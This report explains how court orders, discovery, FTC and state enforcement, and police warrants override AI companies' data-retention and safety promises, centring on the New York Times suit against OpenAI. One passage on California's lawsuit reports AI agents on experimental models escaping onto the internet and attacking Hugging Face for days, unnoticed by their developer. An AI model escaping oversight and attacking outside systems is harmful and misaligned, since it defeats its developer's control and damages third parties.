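# How courts, regulators and contracts can override AI developers' voluntary safety and privacy commitments

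## What AI developers promise and what can overrule them

Companies that develop AI models publish commitments about how they will handle people's data and limit the dangers of their products. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both tell users how long they keep conversations. In this report, a voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety or privacy that no law required the company to make. Since 2025, courts, police, government departments and large customers have pressed AI companies to depart from several such promises. An override occurs when one of these outsiders forces a company to depart from a promise, or makes it very damaging for the company to refuse. How well a promise withstands this pressure depends a good deal on where the company wrote it down and how it worded the exceptions.

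### Five kinds of promise

The most familiar promise is to delete user data. OpenAI says on its help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* that when a user deletes a chat, the company "schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days", with some exceptions.

Business customers often care more about whether their data is used for training, since they do not want their documents to shape a model that competitors also use. OpenAI's API lets other companies' software send prompts and receive answers. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that, since March 2023, API customers' data is "not used to train or improve OpenAI models" unless they opt in.

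Usage restrictions forbid customers from using a model in certain ways, and the public relies on the developer to enforce them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and answers for up to 30 days, partly to enforce its usage policies. Customers who have arranged for it to keep less of their data are responsible for "ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies for safe and responsible use". Promising to police misuse is therefore in tension with promising to delete data.

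Developers make commitments about who gets a model and when they release or withdraw it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models that create elevated risk if people misuse them. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, is "available only to approved partners under limited access programs". Claude Fable 5 is generally available. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that it shares Mythos 5's underlying model but has added safeguards. Anthropic decides which models go on the list, and outsiders have to trust that it makes such choices on safety grounds.

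Finally, companies promise to disclose information they could withhold, or to let outsiders test a model before its release. When a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, OpenAI told users on a page about the case that it would "share meaningful updates, including any changes to the order".

These wordings differ a lot in precision. A judge can check whether a company deleted a file within 30 days, but would find it much harder to decide when an update stops being "meaningful".

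### What legal force a promise has

A reader usually cannot sue for breach of contract over a promise that a company made only in a blog post or an interview, because a contract needs an agreement between particular parties in which each side gives something. In the United States, consumer-protection law still gives such a promise some legal weight. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC, which enforces it, can treat a false statement about something that matters to consumers as deception. In January 2024 the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models that they must keep their commitments, including promises not to train on customers' data, "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

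States have similar laws, and their attorneys general have begun to use them against safety claims as well as privacy claims. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded safety claims. The states cite, among other evidence, OpenAI's pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power, which they say it never fulfilled.

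California followed in November with a suit over what Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) called deceptive safety claims. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments. In July 2026, AI agents running on such models got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of this only from Hugging Face, and that its earlier assurances misled the public. The state is suing under California's unfair-competition law and seeks civil penalties.

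A court may still reject these accusations. A company can also argue that some of its statements were puffery, the legal term for praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. That defence is easier to make for "trustworthy and reliable", a phrase the eight states challenge, than for a stated share of computing power.

A promise in a privacy policy or terms of use is easier to enforce because its wording is fixed and users had some reason to rely on it. "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make," an agency official said in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The FTC's case against OkCupid, a dating service, is a recent example. According to the agency's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid's 2014 policy allowed it to share personal information only with service providers, business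 partners and sister companies, or in response to legal demands, unless users had a chance to opt out. The complaint alleges that in September 2014 OkCupid's operator gave nearly three million user photos, along with demographic and location data, to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. It also alleges that Clarifai fitted none of the permitted categories and that nobody told the users.

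The enforcement came more than eleven years after the transfer, and it was mild. The settlement includes no financial penalty and does not directly address the data Clarifai received, according to PetaPixel's *FTC Says OkCupid Shared Three Million User Photos with Facial Recognition Firm* (2026). OkCupid and its affiliate agreed not to misrepresent their data practices, and their compliance duties will last ten years once a court approves the order, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*. The terms may be mild partly because the FTC sued under Section 13(b), which allows injunctions but, since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, not refunds to consumers. More generally, deception law punishes false statements but seldom makes a company keep its promises, and a company can lower its risk by promising less.

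A negotiated contract gives the customer who signs it more protection. If the AI company breaks a term, the customer can sue for its losses, or sometimes get a judge to order performance, without waiting for a regulator to act. Large customers use such agreements to get zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI company does not store their prompts and answers after replying. These agreements can still contain exceptions. OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must give written notice in advance, and may then store content that its automated classifiers flag and have staff read it. Outsiders generally cannot enforce a contract between two companies, even if they benefit from it.

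### Orders that a promise cannot stop

All these promises run between a company and its users or customers. Courts and investigators have powers that do not depend on what those two sides agreed. The main ones in the United States are these:

| Instrument | Who can issue or use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation order (litigation hold) | A judge, usually at the request of one side in a lawsuit | Makes a party keep data that may be evidence, even if it would normally delete it |
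| Discovery | Each side in a lawsuit, through its lawyers; a judge settles disputes | Makes the other side hand over relevant material before trial |
| Protective order | A judge | Limits who may see material from discovery and what they may do with it |
| Subpoena | A court clerk or a lawyer in a pending case, a grand jury, or an agency with power under a statute | Demands documents or testimony, including from people and companies outside the lawsuit |
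| Warrant | A judge or magistrate, after sworn evidence of probable cause | Lets police search for and obtain specified evidence of a crime |

A subpoena is the easiest of these to obtain because often no judge reviews it first. The recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it, and an issuer who gets an inadequate response has to go to court to enforce it. California's attorney general complains that OpenAI responded to subpoenas about the escaped agents with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A warrant requires more evidence at the outset and gives the recipient less room to negotiate.

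A private promise of confidentiality is normally no defence against a legal demand for information. In a federal civil case, each side can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, unless a legal privilege protects it. Privileges, such as the one for talks between lawyer and client, come from the law, and a company cannot create one by making a promise to its customers. Otherwise, any business could withhold its records from a court by promising somebody to keep them secret. Contract law generally excuses a party from doing what a court or government order forbids, so a company that obeys the order is unlikely to owe its users damages. If it defies the order, it risks fines for contempt.

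Judges consider privacy when deciding how much data a company must hand over, and on what conditions. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, the judge called users' privacy interests "sincere", according to the law firm Jones Walker. He still let the newspaper's side have a sample of chats, because OpenAI would first remove identifying details and a protective order would cover what remained. A promise to delete data also has a practical effect, because a company cannot hand over what it deleted before it had a duty to keep it. A preservation order, however, prevents the company from deleting the data it covers from then on.

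### How a carve-out works

Companies know about these powers, so they write exceptions into their promises. Under the terms for its most capable models, for example, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, except for data that is "subject to a safety investigation" or that the company is "legally required to maintain".

The words "legally required" cover a preservation order or a statute that makes the company keep records. On a natural reading, they do not cover an informal police request, which a company is free to refuse. The other exception depends on Anthropic, which decides when to open a safety investigation. Its companion page on data retention words this exception more broadly, allowing data to be kept past 30 days if automated safety systems have flagged it, with no mention of an investigation. Neither version sets a deadline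 for deleting the excepted data. Both cover only keeping data, and passing it to someone else requires other wording, such as the line in OkCupid's policy about subpoenas and court orders.

OpenAI's exceptions are looser in places. Its promise to delete ChatGPT chats does not cover those it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, and it allows longer storage for "security or legal obligations". OpenAI can also keep API logs for more than 30 days where that is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm", which leaves much to its own judgement.

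A company must obey a court order whether or not its commitment includes an exception for legal duties. The exception mainly protects the company against a charge of deception, since users had notice that the 30-day period was not absolute.

### Consent as a defence

Terms of use can help a company more directly in court. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) describes a proposed class action that Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, filed in federal court on 13 May 2026. She alleges that OpenAI put other companies' tracking code into ChatGPT's website, and that the code sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google without the users' knowledge. The suit relies partly on federal and Californian privacy statutes under which consent is a central question.

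OpenAI argued in a motion of 19 August 2026 that all of Couture's claims fail because she consented by accepting its terms of use and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that third parties may receive their prompts, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). By then Couture had rewritten her complaint to quote OpenAI's publicity, including a report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" and said 40 million people a day consult it. She argues that OpenAI encourages people to confide in the chatbot as they would in a doctor. OpenAI replied that its policies make no exception for health or money questions, as Drecksler (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*. The judge, Marilyn Huff, tentatively set a hearing for 2 November. Press coverage had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

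Other judges have ruled both ways on similar arguments in 2026. In September, one dismissed a suit over voice data because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. In August, another refused to hold a user of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to a clause sending lawsuits to Texas because Grok's screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports. The closest parallel to Couture's case may be a claim that an online pharmacy's tracking code let Meta collect health information. That claim survived a motion to dismiss in June because the plaintiff had sufficiently alleged a lack of consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel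 Wiretap Suit*.

None of these rulings binds Huff, and the question will probably come up again whatever she decides. Another proposed class action, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, accuses OpenAI of misleading users about privacy while outside contractors read their conversations.

### Overrides, carve-outs and changes of mind

A company that keeps data it had said it would delete has often not broken its promise. If a judge orders it to keep the data and its policy has an exception for legal duties, it has kept the promise as written. Users who remembered only the 30 days will still feel that the court overrode the promise, and in practice the general rule they relied on did give way. The clearest overrides occur when no exception fits and the company gives in because an outsider compels it or makes refusal too expensive. OkCupid's policy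 had an exception for legal demands, but nobody had made such a demand, so its transfer of data was neither a permitted exception nor an override, and the FTC treated it as a plain breach.

A company can also reverse its own commitments. In June 2026, Anthropic cited its safety work when it ended zero data retention for its most capable models and introduced its 30-day rule. The law puts some limits on such reversals. FTC staff wrote in a February 2024 post that a business that collects people's data under a privacy promise cannot "unilaterally renege" on that promise afterward. They objected mainly to quiet, retroactive changes to terms, and cited a case from about 2004 against the maker of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses. A staff post is not binding law, but private plaintiffs are making similar complaints. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists *Khan v. Figma*, in which customers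 of a design-software company say that it changed its terms and then opted them into AI training by default.

The FTC's argument depends on data that people handed over while the old promise was in effect. It applies much less strongly to a pledge to test models carefully or to withhold a dangerous one. A company that openly drops such a pledge before anyone has bought a product because of it takes little legal risk under this theory.

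## Deleted ChatGPT conversations kept and disclosed in the New York Times lawsuit

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of Times articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT could recite them to users. Four other news organisations or groups brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles all the cases together, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. District Judge Sidney Stein presides. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages discovery, and either side can ask Stein to review her rulings.

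The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which record what users typed and what the model answered, to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI was continually deleting some of these logs because users had deleted chats or switched off their chat history. Wang first ordered the company to stop deleting them. Months later, she ordered it to hand over 20 million chats from the much larger set it had kept in the ordinary course of business.

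### The order to stop deleting

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep its logs. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked OpenAI's lawyers whether the company could set aside the chats users had asked it to delete, or anonymise them. The lawyers objected to having to keep everything, citing users' wishes and privacy laws in many countries.

Four months later, Wang changed course. Her *Order* of 13 May 2025 required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice. It covered chats that OpenAI would have deleted at a user's request and chats that "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it to delete. Wang noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would set such data aside without an order, and that a new letter from the publishers suggested it was deleting a significant volume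 of chats. In January she had been looking for a narrower arrangement, and a firm offer from OpenAI then to isolate or anonymise deleted chats might have spared users the broad order.

By mentioning privacy laws, Wang made clear that even a legal duty to delete data would not excuse OpenAI. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, except when the data is needed for legal claims. OpenAI told users that it was complying with the order while challenging it.

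OpenAI fought the order, calling it "unduly burdensome" for a service with 300 million weekly users and saying that compliance would take months of engineering time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy*. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), also objected in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* that the publishers' demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users". But the company's rule on deleted chats, quoted on the same page, has an exception for anything OpenAI must keep "for legal or security reasons", and that exception covered Wang's order.

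Within days, Wang declined to reconsider the order because she thought it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI against the value of the data. OpenAI then took its objection to Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). If that inference is right, a sample of surviving chats would understate the amount of copying.

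The inference is weak for any particular user, since people also delete chats about their health, their employer or their marriage. But the publishers did not have to prove it at that stage. They needed only a plausible reason to think that deleted chats differed from the rest, and nobody could check this once OpenAI had destroyed the chats.

### Who was exempt

The order did not affect all of OpenAI's customers equally. Lightcap's page sets out which services it covered:

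| Service | Did the order apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes | OpenAI stored the chats and normally removed deleted ones within 30 days |
| API without a ZDR agreement | Yes | OpenAI stored the logs and normally removed them after 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | The court clarified on 27 May 2025 that it was outside the order |
| ChatGPT Edu | No | OpenAI lists it as exempt alongside Enterprise |
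| API with ZDR | No | OpenAI never logs the prompts and answers, so it had nothing to preserve |

ZDR held up best because it left no data for a court to order preserved. The Enterprise exemption depended on a judge's ruling. According to the publishers, OpenAI has maintained that it does not have "possession, custody, or control" of Enterprise logs, which is the usual legal test for what a party must preserve and produce. That position may help explain why Wang exempted Enterprise. Both protections came with business products. People with free accounts or ordinary monthly subscriptions, and small companies on the Team plan, had only the general deletion promise.

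### What piled up in 136 days

On 9 October 2025 the court approved a negotiated agreement that ended OpenAI's blanket duty to preserve data as of 26 September, according to the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving data from certain accounts, which the agreement identified by internet domain.

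OpenAI normally keeps a deleted chat for up to 30 days, but the order stopped it from erasing deleted chats for 136 days, from 13 May to 26 September 2025. If someone outside Europe had ten chats a day and deleted them every evening, OpenAI would normally hold about 300 of their deleted chats at any time. By 26 September it would have held about 1,660, or five and a half times as many, because 136 days of newly deleted chats were added to the 30 days' worth already awaiting deletion.

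OpenAI kept most of that backlog after the order ended. Chats the user deleted in the 30 days before 26 September had not yet reached their normal deadline, so OpenAI may have been free to remove them on schedule. The deadline for the other 136 days' worth, about 1,360 chats, passed while the order was in force. OpenAI says the data it still holds dates from April to September 2025. The April start fits the example, since a chat deleted in mid-April would have been due for removal in mid-May.

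These figures assume that OpenAI obeyed the order completely, which the publishers dispute.

In an update of 22 October 2025, OpenAI told users that the stored data was "locked down". It said that only a small legal and security team could access the data, that the company would use it solely to meet legal obligations, and that it would not give it to the Times or the court "at this time". The update gave no date for deleting the data. As long as the data exists, others with legal powers, such as police with a warrant, can try to get it.

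A legal duty to preserve evidence can override a promise to destroy data, even one made in a settlement. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the company agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it must keep them for as long as the law requires them as evidence, for example in another lawsuit.

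### From tens of billions of chats to 20 million

During the preservation dispute, the two sides also argued about how many chats the publishers' lawyers could examine. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of chats in the ordinary course of business. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million and said each additional record would add to the cost of retrieving the chats and removing personal details. The publishers accepted the smaller number but reserved the right to ask for more.

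OpenAI's offer of 20 million chats and the publishers' figure of 120 million were both large because the lawyers were looking for something rare. The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sampled chats would contain relevant output. OpenAI had earlier relied on Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate sample sizes, n = z²p(1 − p)/e², where n is the number of records needed, p is the share to be measured, e is the acceptable error, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. Measuring a share of 0.006% to within a tenth of its value takes about 6.4 million chats, while a share of 0.001% takes about 38 million. OpenAI's offer falls between the two and was a reasonable compromise on statistical grounds, though 120 million chats would have measured even the lowest estimated share well.

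In October 2025 OpenAI withdrew from this plan, after spending about two and a half months removing identifying details from the 20 million chats. It proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works, which it said would protect users better. The next day, the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to hand over the whole sample.

She did so on 7 November. In her *Order*, Wang did not decide whether OpenAI had broken an agreement, because she thought full production was appropriate either way. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why de-identification and the existing protective order did not adequately protect its users. She also pointed to a California case between music publishers and Anthropic. OpenAI had cited it to support its sampling method, but the judge in that case later made Anthropic produce its entire sample of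 5 million records.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused in early December. In a footnote to that ruling, she questioned why the company had de-identified all 20 million chats if it never meant to produce them. She wrote that it had changed its mind, or had done the work "as a discovery tactic" or for some other unexplained reason, and she thought none of these explanations reflected well on it.

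Stein upheld both rulings on 5 January 2026, for reasons set out in National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He agreed with Wang that chats containing none of the publishers' text could still matter, because OpenAI was relying on fair use. This defence permits some copying without a licence, depending partly on what the copier does with the work and whether the copying harms the market for the original. How people ordinarily use ChatGPT is relevant to both questions. Stein also found that Wang had given privacy enough weight, because she had relied on the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details and the protective order.

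OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an appeals court ruling about wiretaps in an insider-trading case. Stein found the comparison poor because investigators in that case had secretly recorded phone calls, possibly illegally, whereas ChatGPT users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words and nobody questioned its right to store them. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

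His review was deferential. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he asked whether Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law" and found that they were neither. Another magistrate judge could perhaps have accepted OpenAI's search proposal and also been upheld.

These orders did not cover the deleted chats that OpenAI had set aside under the preservation order. Wang described the 20 million logs as "retained", and Stein stressed that OpenAI had kept them in the normal course of business. Users who had deleted all their chats before the lawyers drew the sample were therefore much less likely to have any handed over than users who had deleted none, even though OpenAI was temporarily barred from completing the deletions.

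### How strong the privacy argument was

OpenAI's best argument, made in its objection of 24 November, was that the publishers themselves expected only a tiny fraction of the sample to support their case (OpenAI, 2025). Their expert estimated that the 20 million chats would contain between 200 and 1,200 relevant ones. To get those, the lawyers would also receive all the others, some of them very personal. By 10 December, OpenAI (2025) was arguing that disclosure on this scale would violate the rule that discovery be proportionate to the needs of the case.

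OpenAI also accused the publishers of a double standard. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) wrote that they had recently resisted handing over 82,150 chat logs generated by one of them, arguing that this would be disproportionate and too burdensome. The comparison is awkward for the publishers, though a newsroom's logs raise separate concerns because they may contain confidential reporting.

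De-identification tools can remove names, phone numbers and addresses, but a chat in which someone describes an unusual job, a small town and a rare illness may still identify them. Wang also relied on the protective order, so *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an opinion piece hostile to the ruling, was unfair to accuse her of assuming that anonymisation "solves everything". National Law Review's more careful summary describes de-identification as lowering the risk without removing it.

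In a letter of 12 November, the publishers' lawyers described privacy as "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). OpenAI had the most to lose from the logs, so it had its own interest in limiting what the publishers saw. It was also speaking for its users' privacy, because they were not parties to the case. Some critics thought it could have protected them better much earlier. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn’t be collecting all this data," Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

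In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) described testimony from an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, about Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how often the models reproduced copyrighted text. They say the project had assembled a set of 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations by June 2023. OpenAI resisted producing this set in early 2026, partly on privacy grounds, but in May 2026 it told the publishers that the set had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer it had provided for inspecting training data. If so, the publishers already had access to nearly four times as many chats as the 20 million whose release OpenAI fought in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI may not have known this, which would suggest that it had poor control over the data.

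The privacy concern could be valid even if OpenAI raised it out of self-interest. The stronger objection to OpenAI's proposal is that the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search, without being able to check whether its method missed altered quotations or partial copies. An independent expert searching the whole sample with terms from both sides might have met both concerns, but Stein's ruling did not require Wang to look for such a solution.

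OpenAI produced the 20 million chats on 15 December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, applied by an AI tool. At a hearing in January, Wang said this came to over a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the end of fact discovery, but the publishers say it still hid some of their own names and web domains. The episode shows that removing every detail that might identify someone can also remove what the lawyers need.

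In addition to the 20 million chats, Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The 88 million matches the 78 million Giraffe conversations plus a second set of 10 million that the publishers describe. With the original sample, this makes 108 million chats, close to the 120 million the publishers first requested.

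### What the chats showed

In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September, OpenAI reported that its expert had searched the 20 million chats and found 24 cases in which ChatGPT reproduced text from the publishers' articles word for word. That is 0.00012%, or about one chat in 830,000. OpenAI repeated the figure in a brief of 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

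By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates:

| Plaintiff | Rate of verbatim copying in user chats |
|---|---|
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% |

The experts cannot all have searched the same 20 million chats. A single match among 20 million would be a rate of 0.000005%, so the lower figure for The Intercept must come from a pool of at least 50 million. The rates also depend on how many articles each publisher has, and the Times alone is suing over about six million. The longest verbatim passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words.

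The count of 24 partly supports OpenAI's earlier complaint, because almost none of the chats contained the plainest form of the copying that the publishers were looking for. But OpenAI now uses the low rate in its own defence, and the rate is more credible because the publishers could search the full sample themselves. If OpenAI had handed over only the results of its own searches, the publishers would have had good reason to distrust the count.

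Besides verbatim copying, the publishers complain about close summaries and about answers that ChatGPT composes after fetching their articles from the web. A search for long identical passages would miss many of these. OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect facts, so an answer that reports them in new words does not infringe.

The publishers' experts also tried to make the models reproduce articles, with more than 250 million prompts and with settings unavailable to ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI says they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. Because such tests show only what a model can be made to produce, the publishers wanted real chats to see what users actually received.

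### The 2026 sanctions motion

The publishers argue that the low count is unreliable because OpenAI spoiled the sample. On 9 July 2026 they asked the court for sanctions. They allege that since the first lawsuit OpenAI has destroyed billions of consumer chats and nearly all of its API logs, and has compressed tens of billions of other chats into a form it said it could not search. According to the motion, OpenAI kept deleting data after Wang's May 2025 order and took no steps to comply because compliance looked difficult.

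That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public statement in June 2025, on Lightcap's page, that the covered content was in a separate, secure system. The two accounts could both be partly true if OpenAI set some data aside and let other data be deleted. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang also raised "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied, given how explicit her order was.

The publishers also object to the sample itself. They say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the chats they had selected, half of those because it had since deleted the originals, and that the substitutions left too few chats in which ChatGPT had drawn on live web pages. OpenAI's continuing duty under the order ended on 26 September 2025, and it did not produce the sample until December, so it may have deleted some of these chats on its ordinary 30-day schedule after the duty ended. The publishers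 answer that OpenAI had a separate duty to keep relevant evidence, starting when the Times sued in December 2023, regardless of what Wang ordered later.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could do. In January 2025, when Wang was first considering the matter, the company said it had no existing means of preserving only the chats that referred to the publishers' content. The publishers say that Project Giraffe had already built tools for searching large sets of chats. If they are right, a much narrower order might have been possible, under which OpenAI searched each month's chats for the publishers' articles, kept the matches and deleted the rest as promised. But searching tens of billions of compressed logs is a different task from searching a prepared set of 78 million, and OpenAI's statements may have been accurate about the larger task.

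The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose, so it could not use the count of 24 in its defence. They also want the court to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial and systematic copying, to tell the jury so, and to award them their legal costs. These are severe requests, and under the federal rules the harshest penalties for lost electronic evidence require proof that a party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A company that deletes chats because it promised users it would has an innocent explanation for deletions made before a court order, but a much weaker one for any that defied an explicit order.

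In its mid-August answer, OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026). It also said the publishers had presented routine discovery practices as misconduct, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

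The motion was still pending on 4 September 2026, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Meanwhile, the publishers have asked for summary judgment against OpenAI over its copying of their articles for training, but not over ChatGPT's answers. They say the court must rule on sanctions before the issue of ChatGPT's answers is ready for decision, according to PPC Land.

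## Warrants, subpoenas and pressure to report users to the police

Police usually want a particular person's account with the name attached, unlike the New York Times and its fellow plaintiffs, who received chats with the writers' names removed. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to give governments such data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety, and to tell the user unless the law or special circumstances prevent it. Since a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, governments have also pressed OpenAI to report users police have not asked about.

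### How US police obtain a conversation

The main US statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which makes it harder for police to get what a person wrote than to get account details. Congress passed it with email and remote computing in mind, and how it applies to chatbots is not fully settled. OpenAI makes much the same distinction between content and account details in its policy on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026.

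| What police want | What they need | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment details | Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation |
| More detailed account records, without the conversations | Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material |
| Prompts, answers and uploaded files | Warrant | Probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime |
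| Any of these in an emergency | A written request, which the company may refuse | Danger of death or serious injury, and no time for legal process |

An investigator can begin with a preservation request, which doesn't require a judge's approval. OpenAI then keeps the user's data for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. A chat the user has just deleted can therefore remain stored while police apply for a warrant.

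The officer then submits the subpoena, order or warrant through an online portal. The document must identify the account, the period and the kinds of records sought, and OpenAI supplies only the data it specifies. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland contract with an Irish subsidiary, so police elsewhere normally have to go through Irish legal channels.

OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or the case is exceptional, for instance when notice could put someone in danger. Anthropic makes a similar promise. These promises matter because US police who use a warrant to get data from a provider generally do not have to tell the user themselves.

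A judge can cancel that protection with a nondisclosure order, often called a gag order. The judge must have reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. OpenAI says it will notify the user once the order expires. By then the police have the data, and only the company could have objected beforehand.

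### How many requests the companies answer

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic reported these figures:

| Request | Received | Data supplied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, account details | 224 | 146 | 65% |
| OpenAI, conversations | 75 | 62 | 83% |
| OpenAI, emergencies | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Anthropic, account details | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Anthropic, conversations | 2 | 2 | 100% |
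| Anthropic, emergencies | 0 | 0 | – |

The companies supplied data more often when police asked for conversations, probably because a judge had already reviewed those requests. The share of requests answered is a poor measure of how hard a company resists, since an unanswered request may have been refused, withdrawn by police or matched to no data. These shares also exclude national security demands, which US law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the half-year.

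Requests for OpenAI users' data are growing fast. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 requests for account details, 146 for conversations and 28 emergency requests. The total of 794 is up from 309 in the previous half-year and 71 in the second half of 2024. The numbers are still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Companies send far more reports without a request from police. US law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079.

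### A warrant that started from two prompts

In October 2025 Forbes reported on what it called the first known warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Agents of the US agency Homeland Security Investigations were looking for the administrator of a child abuse site on the dark web. The suspect told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and shared two of his exchanges with it. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. In the other, ChatGPT wrote a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

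The agents obtained a warrant in Maine that ordered OpenAI to find the account behind these prompts and provide the user's name, addresses, payment details and other conversations. According to Forbes, the court record showed that OpenAI supplied one Excel spreadsheet, which does not establish whether the company handed over any conversations.

Investigators identified the suspect from what he had told the undercover agent about living in Germany and his links to the US military, apparently not from OpenAI's data. Prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man who had worked at a US air base in Germany with conspiring to advertise child abuse material.

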